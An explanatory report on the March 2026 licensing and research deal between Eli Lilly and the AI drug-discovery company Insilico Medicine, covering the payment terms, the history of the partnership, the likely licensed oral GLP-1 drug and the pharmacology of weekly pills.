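# The Eli Lilly and Insilico Medicine drug discovery deal of March 2026

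## The agreement and the terms needed to read it

On March 29, 2026, Insilico Medicine, a Hong Kong-listed company that designs drugs with generative AI, announced a licensing and research agreement with the American drugmaker Eli Lilly. Lilly is to pay $115 million upfront. If drugs from the agreement get through trials, win approval and sell well, further payments could bring the total to about $2.75 billion, and Insilico would also receive a share of sales. In return, Lilly gets exclusive worldwide rights to a group of Insilico's experimental oral drugs, none of which has entered human trials, and the two companies will look for more drugs together. Insilico Medicine (2026) set out these terms in a few sentences of a filing to the Hong Kong stock exchange. Insilico's shares rose as much as 15% when trading opened the next morning, according to Bloomberg Law's *Insilico Shares Surge on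 AI Drug Development Deal with Eli Lilly* (2026).

Lilly, an Indiana company, sells Mounjaro for type 2 diabetes and Zepbound for obesity. In *Eli Lilly and Insilico Medicine forge $2.75bn AI-driven R&D pact*, Kartal Allen (2026) credited those two drugs with lifting Lilly's market value to $1 trillion. The trade publication BioPharma Dive ranks it first among large drugmakers by valuation. Like its rivals, Lilly will lose sales as the patents on its best-selling drugs expire, which is partly why it buys experimental drugs from other companies.

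Insilico is far smaller. Alex Zhavoronkov founded it in 2014, at first to offer AI as an alternative to animal testing, according to Fierce Biotech's *Lilly further embraces Insilico's AI tech, inking R&D collab* (2026). It is a Cayman Islands company with its main Hong Kong office in the city's Science Park, and it issues press releases from Cambridge, Massachusetts, so some news reports call it a Hong Kong company and others an American one. It listed in Hong Kong on December 30, 2025 and raised about $293 million. Its 2025 revenue was $56.2 million, according to Insilico Medicine's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2025* (2026), which came out on the same day as the Lilly agreement. Lilly's first payment is about twice that. Insilico had no drug on the market. Its most advanced candidate, rentosertib, for a scarring disease of the lungs, had finished a mid-stage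 trial in China.

### From target to approval

How much Lilly bought depends on how far along the drugs are in development. Drug discovery usually starts with a target, the protein or other molecule in the body that researchers want a drug to act on. Chemists then look for hits, which are compounds with measurable activity against the target. They turn hits into leads by improving their potency, their selectivity, and the way the body absorbs and clears them. They then refine the leads until one molecule, the preclinical candidate, seems good enough to try in people. Most of Insilico's drugs are small molecules, chemically synthesized compounds that patients can usually take as a pill.

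Insilico says it takes 12 to 18 months on average to get from the search for a target to a preclinical candidate, compared with 4.5 years by traditional methods. On an earnings call in August 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) said its usual standard for a candidate includes 28-day studies in at least two animal species. It placed the candidate one step before clinical trials. That step consists of further laboratory and animal studies, known as IND-enabling studies. Citing a 2010 paper by Steven Paul, Zhavoronkov said about 30% of candidates in the industry fail at this step. He said none of Insilico's had failed there so far, but he expected some would.

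IND stands for investigational new drug. A company that wants to begin human trials in the United States must file an IND application with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and other regulators, including China's, run a similar procedure. The application contains the animal data, details of manufacturing and the plan for the trial. According to the FDA's *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research for patients, the agency has 30 days to review it and seldom orders a company to hold off. Three phases of trials follow, with these typical dimensions:

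| Trial | Main purpose | Participants | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Safety and dosage | 20 to 100 healthy volunteers or patients | Several months |
| Phase 2 | Side effects and early signs of benefit | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years |
| Phase 3 | Proof of benefit, and rarer side effects | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years |

The FDA estimates that about 70% of drugs in Phase 1 move on to the next phase, as do about a third of those in Phase 2. If a drug gets through Phase 3, the company applies for approval to sell it. The FDA's review takes six to ten months, according to *From research studies to your pharmacy shelves*, Antidote's general guide for patients.

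Even at the upper end, the trial lengths in the table add up to less than seven years. Actual programs take longer because companies struggle to enroll patients and lose time between trials. *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026), by IQVIA, a company that runs trials and sells health data, gives a median of 10 years for all of clinical development in 2025. IQVIA's figure varies by year; Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026) reports 8.9 years for 2024. ASPE, the policy office of the US health department, gives an older estimate from a 2016 study of about 95 months, or eight years, for the clinical stage, after 31 months of laboratory and animal work.

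Insilico described all the drugs that Lilly licensed as "in preclinical development". That phrase could cover both a preclinical candidate in its last animal studies and a molecule that chemists were still adjusting. Even a drug that entered Phase 1 in 2027 would finish clinical development around 2037 if it took IQVIA's median time.

Lilly can also stop developing a drug at several points. The CBO (2025), the budget office of the US Congress, models a drug company as deciding four times whether to fund a drug, once before preclinical studies and once before each of the three phases of clinical trials. Insilico had already made the first decision for the licensed drugs. Lilly will make the other three because it holds the rights to develop them.

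### What Lilly pays, and when

The agreement contains three kinds of payment. Lilly owes the upfront payment, $115 million, on signing or soon after, whether or not any drug succeeds. It owes a milestone payment only if a stated event happens, and would pay each one once. Insilico listed development, regulatory and commercial milestones. In licenses like this, a development milestone is typically the start of a trial, a regulatory one is an approval in a major market, and a commercial one is the first year in which sales pass an agreed level.

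Royalties, by contrast, recur for as long as the drug sells under the license. They are a percentage of sales, and in a tiered royalty the percentage changes as sales pass set levels. As a hypothetical example, if the rate were 8% on the first $1 billion of annual sales and 12% on anything above that, a drug with $2 billion in annual sales would earn its originator $80 million on the first billion and $120 million on the second, for a total of $200 million that year.

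The deal's headline value of $2.75 billion is the upfront payment plus every milestone payment that could fall due. The milestone payments total about $2.635 billion. This is the contingent value, which Lilly owes only as the milestones are met. The upfront payment is therefore a little over 4% of the headline value, a smaller share than in Insilico's earlier partnerships. In its annual results, Insilico valued its partnerships on seven drugs at up to $2,174.8 million, of which up to $130.3 million, or 6%, was upfront. However, those seven include drugs at later stages, and a buyer normally pays more upfront for a drug with some human data.

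Insilico would collect the full headline value only if every program hit every target in the contract, including the sales targets, so the figure is not a forecast. Insilico could also receive more than this amount, because the headline value excludes royalties. On a drug that sold very well, royalties could exceed the milestones. Estimating what the contingent part is worth today requires a separate calculation that accounts for the odds of failure and the years of waiting.

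### A license to drugs, and a research program

Insilico described two arrangements covered by a single price. In the first, it grants Lilly an exclusive worldwide license for the "development, manufacturing, and commercialization" of oral drugs that Insilico already has. In the second, the companies will run several research programs on targets that Lilly selects. Insilico will supply Pharma.AI, its software tools for choosing targets, designing molecules and predicting trial outcomes, and Lilly will contribute its experience with the diseases and with drug development.

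The license and the research programs carry different risks. Under the license, Lilly gets molecules that it could examine before it signed. Under the research programs, there may be no molecule yet, and Insilico has to produce one against a protein that Lilly chose for its own reasons. A failure under the license would count against Insilico's existing drugs, whereas a failure in the research programs might only mean that the protein was a poor target.

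An exclusive license gives one company the sole right to do the things it covers. It normally excludes the owner too, so Insilico could not develop a licensed drug itself or offer it to Pfizer. Insilico would ordinarily still own the patents, which makes this a license rather than a sale. Companies often divide drug rights by territory. In December 2025, Insilico licensed an anemia drug to TaiGen Biotechnology for Greater China alone and kept the rights elsewhere. Lilly's license is worldwide, so Insilico has no remaining territories to sell rights to for those drugs.

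The license may also be limited to particular diseases. Insilico wrote that it covers therapeutics "for certain indications", an indication being a disease or condition that a drug treats. Reuters' *Insilico Medicine secures $2.75 billion drug collaboration with Eli Lilly* (2026) paraphrases this as drug candidates "for selected disease areas". Only the contract would show whether the wording restricts Lilly's rights to those diseases or just describes what the drugs are for. If it restricts them, Insilico might keep the right to use the same molecules for other diseases.

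Some reports described the license quite differently. *Insilico Medicine Signs $2.75B AI Drug Discovery Partnership With Eli Lilly* (2026), published by HLTH, a company that runs health industry conferences, said Lilly received an exclusive global license to use the Pharma.AI platform itself. That would be a much bigger concession, because Insilico relies on the platform for all its other work and Lilly's competitors would lose access to it.

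Insilico's own text does not support this reading. In the stock exchange filing, "exclusive" describes the license for oral drugs. The next sentence lists Pharma.AI as Insilico's contribution to the joint research and does not mention exclusivity. The press release from Insilico Medicine (2026) has the same two sentences, and its subheading describes the license as "for a portfolio of programs". WSGR, the law firm that advised Insilico on the agreement, also described a license to drugs.

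Insilico's conduct since March also suggests that Lilly does not hold the platform exclusively. In July 2026, Insilico announced that the Japanese drugmaker Takeda would use Pharma.AI in a collaboration worth up to $600 million. According to Insilico's *Interim Report 2026* (2026), the company also earned $2.7 million from software in the first half of the year, mostly from subscriptions to parts of the platform, and in June it agreed to look for drugs with SK Biopharmaceuticals of South Korea. The mix-up is understandable, because Lilly had licensed Insilico's software in 2023 in their first agreement.

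Insilico's announcement ties the exclusive license to drugs already in preclinical development and leaves open who will own any later drugs from the joint research. Kartal Allen wrote that Lilly will hold exclusive worldwide rights to any candidates created under the agreement. This is plausible, because Insilico's interim report mentions collaborations with drug companies in which Insilico retains no intellectual property, and a company that picks the targets and pays for the work would usually want the results.

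### What the companies kept private

The announcement, which Insilico filed voluntarily, left out most of what an outsider would need to value the agreement. Insilico did not disclose the names or number of the licensed drugs, which the press release called a "portfolio", or the diseases involved. pharmaphorum's *Lilly puts up to $2.75bn into Insilico alliance* (2026) noted the lack of detail and cited a *Financial Times* report, based on unnamed sources, that one of the drugs is a GLP-1 receptor agonist for diabetes, which acts on the receptor for a gut hormone. Insilico's interim report in August restated the terms but still identified none of the drugs.

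BioSpace's *Lilly Doubles Down on Insilico's AI Medicines, Bets up to $2.75B* (2026) pointed out that the companies also gave no breakdown of the conditional milestone payments. The milestone schedule affects how much Insilico is likely to receive and when. If $300 million of the $2.635 billion were due by the start of Phase 2, Insilico would have a fair chance of receiving much of that within a few years. If nearly all of the total depended on sales targets, it would wait a decade or more for most of the money and might never get it. The announcement also does not divide the $115 million, or the milestones, between the licensed drugs and the joint research.

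There is only indirect evidence about the royalty rates. Leah Liu, Insilico's head of capital markets, told investors on the August call that the rates in most of its deals run from high single digits to the mid-teens. Later on the call, Zhavoronkov put them at high single or low double digits. Neither was speaking specifically about Lilly. On a drug with annual sales of $2 billion, a flat 15% royalty would be $140 million a year more than a flat 8% royalty.

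Finally, neither company has disclosed the termination rights. Large drugmakers commonly keep the right to drop a licensed drug on notice. They may use it even when nothing is wrong with the drug, for example because their strategy has changed or they have a better molecule of their own. In August, Zhavoronkov said Insilico sometimes prefers a mid-sized partner because a large one might take a drug to Phase 2 and then lose interest. If Lilly dropped the drug, the undisclosed terms would determine whether Insilico got it back, whether the trial data came with it, and whether Insilico had to pay for them.

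## How the partnership grew from 2023 to 2026

Lilly became an Insilico customer in 2023, when it licensed the company's software. In November 2025 it hired Insilico to look for drugs, and in December it bought shares in the company. The dates and sizes of the earlier contracts only partly support Insilico's account of the March 2026 agreement as the next step in Lilly's growing confidence.

### The 2023 software license

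The companies kept the first agreement private at the time, according to Fierce Biotech's *Lilly continues AI push, inking $100M-plus research pact with Insilico*. Insilico's customers can subscribe to its Pharma.AI software or install one or both of the main programs on their own systems. PandaOmics ranks possible targets, and Chemistry42 proposes molecules. An installed copy suits a drugmaker that would rather not send its unpublished targets to another company. Insilico has not specified which option Lilly bought, but Lilly's own scientists would have run the software in either case.

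Lilly probably paid little for the software by its own standards. In a draft prospectus from May 2025, Insilico Medicine reported software revenue of $3.4 million from all its customers in 2023. In 2025 it had software revenue of $4.9 million and 181 subscribers, or about $27,000 per subscriber, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. Lilly may have paid many times the average, but is unlikely to have paid more than a few million dollars a year.

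Lilly carried nearly all the risk of failure, because a software customer pays its fee whether or not the program ever leads to a drug. Insilico's main risk was that Lilly would not renew. In exchange, Lilly got a cheap way to test the software. Its chemists could run it on problems they had already solved and see whether the proposed molecules were any good and whether anyone could make them in a laboratory. Lilly's conclusions are not public. Zhavoronkov called Lilly a "valued user" of the software in Insilico's November 2025 press release, but that is Insilico's description of its own customer and doesn't show what Lilly thought of the software.

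### The November 2025 research collaboration

In the second agreement, Lilly bought research from Insilico's scientists. According to Insilico Medicine's *Insilico and Lilly enter a research and licensing collaboration* (2025), Insilico would generate, design and optimize compounds against targets defined in the agreement, and Lilly would contribute its knowledge of the diseases and drug development. The word "licensing" in the title implies that Lilly would get rights to the resulting compounds, but Insilico did not describe those rights.

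Accounts of the November agreement's price differ slightly. Insilico wrote that it could receive "over $100 million including an upfront, milestone payments, and tiered royalties". BioSpace reported up to $100 million in upfront and milestone payments, with royalties on top. BioSpace's way of counting is more common, and Insilico may have been listing the kinds of payment without meaning that they all add up to the $100 million. The size of the upfront payment is unknown. The $115 million that Lilly guaranteed four and a half months later was probably more than the most it could have owed under the November agreement, excluding royalties.

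Under this agreement, the two companies shared the risk. If the research failed, Lilly would lose its upfront payment and Insilico would miss the milestone payments, which probably made up most of the total. Insilico therefore had more at stake than it did as a software vendor. Lilly could watch Insilico's chemists and laboratories work on a problem that mattered to Lilly, and compare the resulting compounds with its own, without committing the whole sum.

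### From tools to assets

In March 2026, Lilly licensed molecules that Insilico had already made, and the companies agreed to a new round of joint research. This changed how they divided the risk. Insilico had paid to discover the licensed drugs and had covered the cost of any failures along the way, so Lilly could choose from the molecules that had succeeded so far. Lilly would now pay for the human trials, which cost far more than discovery. If the drugs fail, Lilly loses the $115 million and whatever it has spent on development, while Insilico loses only the chance of further payments.

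Zhavoronkov described the three agreements as a progression "from tools to collaboration to assets", where an asset is a drug candidate. He told the longevity news site Lifespan.io, in *Insilico and Eli Lilly Announce a Major Collaboration*, that this showed growing confidence in the platform's output as well as the platform. The idea is reasonable because a buyer that is unsure of a supplier can start with a small purchase and use what it learns to decide on a larger one.

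The timing of the last step is a problem, however, because only 139 days separated the second announcement from the third. Insilico usually takes 12 to 18 months to produce a preclinical candidate, so the November collaboration had almost certainly not delivered one by March. Lilly might have seen early compounds by then and formed a view of Insilico's team. The two companies were also probably already discussing the license when they announced the research collaboration, since negotiations over a package of drugs often take months. Lilly's most useful evidence would have been the laboratory and animal data on the licensed molecules, which it could have studied without any earlier relationship.

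Zhavoronkov is also the chief executive of Insilico, the seller in the deal, and held 7.6% of its shares after the listing. The two most enthusiastic outside commenters in the Lifespan.io article had ties to Insilico too. Garri Zmudze's venture firm was an early investor, and Alexey Strygin was an early member of the company's team. Both said the deal validated AI drug discovery.

Lilly has said much less. In a March statement quoted in ChemDiv's *Lilly expands AI drug development with Insilico deal worth up to $2.75B*, Andrew Adams, Lilly's group vice president of molecule discovery, called Insilico's discovery capabilities "a powerful complement" to Lilly's expertise in clinical development. He also said the collaboration would let Lilly explore new mechanisms and identify potential drugs faster. In these remarks, he described what Lilly hopes to gain but did not mention how the software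 performed after 2023 or assess the licensed molecules.

In a CNBC interview reposted by the Chinese website VBData, Zhavoronkov said Lilly was better than Insilico "in some areas of AI". This may be one reason Lilly would want Insilico's molecules more than its tools. A company with strong software of its own has less need to license someone else's, but it may still want a promising compound that another company found first.

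### Lilly's shares in Insilico

Lilly became a shareholder in Insilico between the second and third agreements. Insilico had dropped earlier applications to list in Hong Kong, according to pharmaphorum's *Insilico ends 2025 with $293m Hong Kong IPO*. It listed on December 30, 2025, selling 94.7 million shares at HK$24.05 each. Members of the Hong Kong public applied for about 1,427 times the number of shares set aside for them.

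Insilico's share sale raised HK$2.28 billion, or about $293 million, before expenses of roughly $32 million. In January, the banks used their option to take another 14.2 million shares, which at the same price adds about $44 million, for a gross total of around $337 million. pharmaphorum reported that the listing took the total Insilico had raised since its founding well past $1 billion. However, the private funding rounds in the company's draft prospectus add up to about $530 million, so the total with the listing would be closer to $870 million.

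Lilly was one of 15 cornerstone investors in Insilico's Hong Kong IPO. In Hong Kong, a cornerstone investor agrees before the sale to buy shares at the offer price. It gets a guaranteed allocation and promises to hold the shares for a set period, usually six months. The 15 investors put in a total of $115 million, according to Cooley's *Insilico Medicine Announces HK$2.28 Billion IPO* (2025). Lilly's upfront payment three months later was also $115 million, but the two sums are unrelated.

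Lilly made a small investment of about $5 million. In its announcement of the share allotments, Insilico Medicine listed 1,617,500 shares for Lilly, or 0.29% of the company. The investment firms Oaktree and Schroders each took three times as many. Most of the other cornerstone investors also received extra shares in the general sale to institutions, but Lilly did not. Insilico nonetheless featured Lilly prominently in its annual report, noting that this was Lilly's first cornerstone investment in a healthcare company and citing it as a sign of confidence in the platform.

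In the allotment announcement, Insilico also identified Lilly as a customer and said it was neither an existing shareholder nor a close associate of one. So Lilly apparently held no shares directly when it signed the 2023 and November 2025 agreements. In March 2026 it held shares that it had promised not to sell until June 29.

### The Asian venture fund

The *Financial Times* reported that Lilly is a major investor in Insilico through its Asian venture capital arm, according to a March article in pharmaphorum. This almost certainly refers to Lilly Asia Ventures, now known as LAV. Three LAV funds together owned 3.2% of Insilico after the listing, a stake worth about $55 million at the offer price. That stake was substantial, but smaller than the 8.3% held by an investment vehicle of the private equity firm Warburg Pincus.

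Lilly set up LAV in 2008 to invest in Asian life science companies, but LAV became independent in 2011, according to the trade publication AVCJ, so it is misleading to call it Lilly's arm today. BioCentury's *Local leverage* (2017) reports that Lilly was the only outside investor in the first two funds, but LAV brought in others for its third fund in 2015. American institutions supplied most of the $450 million in the fourth fund, according to AVCJ (2017). The Insilico shares belong to three later funds: Fund V, Fund VI and a companion to Fund VI.

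A venture fund's general partner normally controls it and chooses the investments, while the limited partners supply most of the money and have little say. In the draft prospectus, Insilico traced the general partners of all three LAV funds to companies wholly owned by Yi Shi, whom it classified as an independent third party. In the allotment announcement, Insilico marked another cornerstone investor, Taibai Investments, as a close associate of an existing shareholder. It did not mark Lilly this way, as it presumably would have if Lilly had controlled the LAV funds.

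The available evidence fairly convincingly rules out Lilly's control of the LAV funds, but Lilly may have been a passive investor in one or more of them. Insilico stated that both the general and limited partners of another venture firm, Qiming, were independent, but its description of LAV includes no such statement about the limited partners.

### Gateway Labs

Zhavoronkov also told CNBC that Insilico would join the Lilly Gateway Labs community as part of the March deal. Gateway Labs is a group of research sites where young biotechnology companies lease laboratory space and get access to Lilly's resources and expertise. Fierce Biotech's *Eli Lilly expands innovation reach with another global Gateway Lab* reported that more than 20 companies had used the sites and Lilly had opened one in Beijing. Lilly also funds some resident companies, according to *Lilly Gateway Labs*, a page by the Californian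 life science association Biocom.

Lilly does not appear to have confirmed Insilico's entry, and Zhavoronkov did not explain what it would involve. Insilico already runs a laboratory in Suzhou, so it needs bench space less than a typical start-up does. It would probably benefit more from regular contact with Lilly's scientists, particularly for the joint research. Joining would not in itself give Lilly any ownership of Insilico.

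### Whether repeat business is evidence of quality

Lilly's stake in Insilico was too small to give it much reason to overpay, whether to lift Insilico's share price or to keep a struggling investment alive. Lilly held 0.29% of the shares, so its portion of the $115 million it paid to Insilico comes to about $330,000. Even if all the money in the LAV funds had been Lilly's, the portion would be only about $4 million. The 15% jump in Insilico's share price after the announcement added about $750,000 to the value of the shares Lilly had bought for $5 million, or perhaps twice that at the higher price they had reached by March. Lilly could not yet sell those shares.

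Insilico had more to gain from the overlap. It announced the research collaboration about five weeks before it published its prospectus, when a well-known customer would help attract investors. Other customers also held shares after the listing. The Chinese drugmaker Fosun, which began a collaboration with Insilico in 2021, held 1.9% through a subsidiary, and Qilu Pharmaceutical, which signed a deal worth up to about $120 million, held 0.6%. Because of these stakes, Insilico's lists of partners and investors are not fully independent endorsements, though the stakes do not make the contracts suspect.

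Lilly's repeat business is some evidence of the quality of Insilico's molecules. Lilly employs its own medicinal chemists and had access to the software for around two years before it paid for joint research, which it probably would not have done if the molecules had been consistently poor. Other customers have also returned, including Tenacia Biotechnology, which began working with Insilico on brain diseases in 2025 and expanded its agreement in March 2026 to a value of up to $94.75 million.

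However, outsiders mostly hear about the customers who come back. Insilico says it collaborates with 13 of the 20 largest drugmakers, but a company that lets its subscription lapse has no reason to announce it. The number of subscribers rose from 153 to 181 in 2025, but this is a net figure, so many subscribers could have left during the year. Satisfaction with the software is also weak evidence about a particular molecule, since a good tool can still produce a drug that fails in people. The size of the upfront payment is stronger evidence than Lilly's return, because Lilly risked a large sum on drugs whose data it could inspect.

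A milestone payment under the November 2025 agreement would be even more informative, because it would show that the joint research had met a goal set in advance. At Insilico's usual pace, the first preclinical candidates from that work should arrive between November 2026 and May 2027.

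## Which drugs Lilly licensed

By late August 2026, when Insilico published its half-year results, neither company had named any of the licensed drugs. The best-supported candidate is an oral GLP-1 receptor agonist, which was first mentioned in a press report that Insilico's filings now support. There is much less evidence about the rest of the package.

### The evidence for a GLP-1 drug

The *Financial Times* reported on March 29, before the announcement, that the deal included a GLP-1 drug. The report also gave the correct upfront payment, according to Reuters' *Eli Lilly to sign $2 billion deal for AI drug development* (2026), so its unnamed sources apparently knew the terms. Other outlets, including pharmaphorum, repeated the GLP-1 claim without adding evidence.

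A second clue is that Insilico had recently updated the pipeline page on its website to show a GLP-1 candidate as out-licensed to an undisclosed partner, according to the health news site STAT in *AI drug developer Insilico Medicine and Lilly ink commercialization deal*. Zhavoronkov declined to tell STAT which drugs Lilly had licensed. He praised Lilly's Mounjaro, which he takes, and said he wanted to "develop the next one", but this is at most a hint because he had been praising Lilly for a year.

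The pipeline tables in Insilico's filings show the same change. In May 2025, Insilico Medicine's *Application Proof*, the draft prospectus, listed a GLP-1 receptor agonist for metabolic diseases, with a long half-life "for once-weekly administration". Insilico had licensed out three drugs by then, all for cancer, so the GLP-1 drug was still its own. The table Insilico published on the day of the Lilly deal listed three drugs to which it kept no rights, and one undisclosed partner. A month later, its annual report listed four such drugs and two undisclosed partners. Insilico Medicine's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) shows that the added drug was the once-weekly GLP-1 drug, which now had an undisclosed partner and no territory in which Insilico kept the rights.

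That partner is unlikely to be another company, because Insilico's running total of contract values rose from more than $4.6 billion in the March results to more than $7.5 billion in the April annual report. Lilly's $2.75 billion accounts for nearly all of the increase, and a worldwide license for a GLP-1 pill would probably have cost another buyer much more than the remainder. Given all the evidence, the chance that Lilly licensed a GLP-1 drug is above 90%.

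### A weekly pill or a daily one

It is less certain which GLP-1 drug Lilly licensed. The tables from May 2025 to August 2026 all describe a weekly drug, but in a press release for the BIO-Europe conference in November 2025, Insilico described a "fully biased once-daily oral GLP-1R agonist". Insilico may have had two molecules, or it may have changed its plans for a single molecule without updating the tables.

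*AI Drug Development Eyes Obesity Treatment*, a Korean article published by Asia Business Daily two days after the deal, reported as fact that Lilly had licensed a weekly pill, but cited only unnamed industry sources. It also described the deal as covering a single molecule, although Insilico had announced several, so the article may be based only on Insilico's public table.

The contract could cover both versions. When Insilico licensed a cancer drug to the American company Exelixis in 2023, the license included every other compound Insilico controlled against the same target. If Lilly's contract has similar wording, Lilly has the rights to all of Insilico's GLP-1 compounds. Otherwise the weekly drug is the better guess, because it is the only GLP-1 entry marked as licensed in the table.

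### The rest of the package

In its press release about the deal, Insilico Medicine described a portfolio of programs "spanning multiple therapeutic areas", so Lilly licensed more than one drug. However, the August table includes only one preclinical drug for which an undisclosed partner has worldwide rights. The others are presumably missing from the table, which covers only selected programs. It lists 24 programs, while Insilico counted 33 molecules that had reached at least the preclinical candidate stage, so at least nine are missing.

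The table does rule some drugs out. In August, Insilico still had worldwide rights to a pill that lowers lipoprotein(a), a blood particle linked to heart disease, and to another that blocks the receptor for the stress hormone cortisol. It also still had ISM0676, an obesity drug that blocks the receptor for the gut hormone GIP. (Oddly, Lilly's Mounjaro activates that receptor and also causes weight loss.)

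Two other programs are missing from Insilico's later tables, but the timing is a poor match for the Lilly deal. In November 2025 Insilico was refining compounds aimed at amylin, a hormone that reduces appetite. That program was already missing from the March table, which still listed the GLP-1 drug as Insilico's own. A breast cancer program against the protein CDK4 was still in the April table, after the GLP-1 license appeared there, and was gone by August. Insilico may simply have stopped work on both.

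Insilico's results announcements give no laboratory or animal data for the GLP-1 drug. They report a weight loss of up to 31.3% in obese mice carrying the human GIP receptor, but those mice received a different drug, ISM0676, together with semaglutide, the active ingredient of Novo Nordisk's Wegovy. The result is therefore weak evidence about what Lilly licensed.

### How a small molecule can imitate a hormone

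GLP-1 is a peptide, a short chain of amino acids that the gut releases after a meal. Its receptor sits in the outer membrane of insulin-producing cells in the pancreas and of some cells in the brain. One end of the hormone attaches to the part of the receptor outside the cell, and the other end pushes into a pocket between the receptor's seven membrane-spanning coils. This shifts the coils and activates a G protein, a relay molecule on the inside of the membrane. A pancreatic cell then releases more insulin if blood sugar is high, and the signal in the brain reduces appetite.

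Drugmakers first copied the hormone, a peptide. The digestive tract breaks peptides down, so patients have to inject most of these drugs, according to *Molecule of the Month* on PDB-101, the Protein Data Bank's educational site. Rybelsus, a pill form of semaglutide for type 2 diabetes, only partly solves this problem. Very little of each dose reaches the blood, and its effect on weight is limited.

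A small molecule survives digestion more easily, but it is far too small to touch the receptor everywhere the hormone does. The receptor moves between inactive and active shapes, and a compound that fits into the upper part of the pocket can still hold the receptor in an active shape. Because the compound touches the receptor in so few places, small differences in the receptor matter a great deal. Several of these compounds depend on an amino acid that humans and monkeys have at one position and mice lack, so researchers have to test them in monkeys or in mice with a human receptor.

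The word "biased" in Insilico's press release refers to a drug's effect inside the cell. Besides activating the G protein, the receptor normally attracts proteins called arrestins, which dampen the signal and help pull the receptor into the cell. A fully biased drug would activate the G protein without attracting arrestins. This is meant to keep more receptors on the cell surface and make the effect last longer, but it isn't settled that patients benefit.

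### Why a weekly pill is hard to make

A drug's half-life is the time the body takes to remove half of it. The fraction left after time *t* is 2^(−*t*/half-life). A half-life of 36 hours is within the range reported in early trials of Lilly's daily pill orforglipron. At that half-life, 2^(−168/36), or about 4%, of the drug is left after a week (168 hours). With a half-life of 168 hours, 50% is left.

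| Half-life | Left after one day | Left after one week | Highest level compared with lowest, on weekly doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 hours | 63% | 4% | 25 times |
| 84 hours | 82% | 25% | 4 times |
| 168 hours | 91% | 50% | 2 times |

The last column assumes the gut absorbs each dose quickly. GLP-1 drugs commonly cause nausea and vomiting, especially when the dose rises, so a 25-fold swing would probably make patients sick at the start of the week and leave them with too little drug at the end. Weekly dosing becomes practical somewhere toward the bottom of the table.

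Makers of injected drugs lengthened the half-life by making the molecule bigger. Liraglutide, a daily injection, has a fatty side chain that binds to albumin, a large protein in the blood, which slows the drug's removal by the kidneys. Semaglutide uses a similar chain and has a half-life of about a week. The weekly drug dulaglutide is joined to part of an antibody. A small molecule that has to cross the gut wall can't carry attachments of that size. Chemists instead change the parts of the molecule that liver enzymes break down, or make it spread further into the tissues, where the liver and kidneys can't remove it.

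The choice between these approaches affects the dose. A drug's half-life is proportional to the volume through which it spreads, divided by its clearance, the rate at which the body removes it. If chemists lengthen the half-life from 36 to 168 hours entirely by slowing clearance, clearance falls by a factor of 4.7, and a weekly pill needs only about 1.5 times the old daily dose to keep the same average level in the blood. If they do it entirely by spreading the drug into the tissues, clearance stays the same and the weekly pill must contain seven times the old daily dose.

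Large doses are a concern because everything the gut absorbs passes through the liver first. Pfizer stopped developing two small-molecule GLP-1 drugs, danuglipron and lotiglipron, after signs of liver damage. Liver damage would be harder to manage with a drug that has a one-week half-life, since about 6% of it would remain four weeks after the last pill.

A weekly pill also needs reliable absorption, not just a long half-life. Oral bofanglutide, a peptide, has a mean half-life of about a week, but investigators presented it as a once-daily pill, HMP Global Learning Network reported. The gut absorbs only a small and variable share of a swallowed peptide, and daily doses even out the variation. A well-absorbed small molecule would largely avoid that problem, which is one reason to try making a weekly pill with one instead of a peptide.

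### Orforglipron and its rivals

Lilly already had its own small-molecule GLP-1 pill, the once-daily orforglipron, when it signed the deal. The pill was nearing commercialization at the end of March 2026, according to Asia Business Daily. In a Phase 3 trial in people with type 2 diabetes, it reduced body weight by up to 7.9% and lowered blood sugar.

Lilly has also tested orforglipron as a follow-up to injections. In a trial reported by BioWorld, people switched to orforglipron or a placebo after 72 weeks on their highest tolerated doses of Wegovy or Zepbound. After a year, those on orforglipron had kept off significantly more of the weight they had lost than those on the placebo. This matters commercially because people tend to regain weight when they stop the injections, and some would rather not inject themselves for life.

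Rival drugmakers are developing daily pills of the same kind. Northwestern University's *New GLP-1 Drug Promotes Weight Loss in Obesity* reports that aleniglipron, from Structure Therapeutics, reduced weight by up to 12% after 36 weeks in a Phase 2 trial. That trial enrolled people with obesity or overweight. People with diabetes usually lose less weight on GLP-1 drugs, so the result doesn't show that aleniglipron is stronger than orforglipron. ADA Meeting News' *Oral small-molecule GLP-1 RA improves blood glucose and weight reduction* reports that AstraZeneca's elecoglipron reduced weight and A1C, a measure of long-term blood sugar, in two Phase 2b trials. Roche is also developing a candidate, CT-996.

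All of these are years ahead of Insilico's drug, which may not finish its trials until around 2037. By then patients may have several daily pills to choose from, and doctors will have long experience with them. To compete, Insilico's drug would have to offer something the others lack, such as a weekly dose. If it were another daily pill, it would need a clear advantage in weight loss or side effects.

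### Why Lilly might want a second pill

Convenience is the most obvious reason. Patients who now take a weekly injection could switch to a weekly pill without changing their routine, and Lilly could sell it for maintenance after Zepbound. It is unclear how much patients would value a weekly pill over a daily one, since many people already take daily pills for blood pressure or cholesterol. Orforglipron, a daily pill, already lets patients avoid injections, which is a larger advantage than taking a pill less often.

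The long wait also has an upside for Lilly, because patents on a molecule designed later would normally outlast those on orforglipron. A successor that reached the market in the late 2030s could replace some of the sales Lilly would lose to generic copies when the orforglipron patents expire. It would also give Lilly some protection if orforglipron turned out to have a rare side effect that appeared only after millions of people had taken it. That protection would be greatest if the two molecules were chemically unrelated, but Insilico has not published its molecule's structure.

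Lilly may also want a drug it can combine with others. It is much easier to put two small molecules into one tablet than to combine a pill with an injected peptide. But both drugs need to suit the same dosing schedule, so a weekly GLP-1 drug would combine well only with another weekly drug, and few exist.

Finally, Lilly may have licensed the molecule partly to hold it in reserve. The exclusive license keeps the drug from Pfizer, Novo Nordisk and other rivals while Lilly waits to see how well orforglipron sells and whether competitors develop a weekly pill of their own. This option is cheap by Lilly's standards because the $115 million upfront payment covers the whole agreement, but Insilico could wait years for a milestone payment.

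Contracts usually limit how long a buyer can do this. Exelixis had to make "commercially reasonable efforts" to win approval for at least one licensed product and sell it in the United States, in Britain or a major EU market, and in Japan or China. Lilly may have accepted a similar duty. Such wording typically lets a drugmaker argue that a drug was not worth pursuing, particularly when the company has a better one. Lilly would find it harder to justify doing nothing with a promising molecule.

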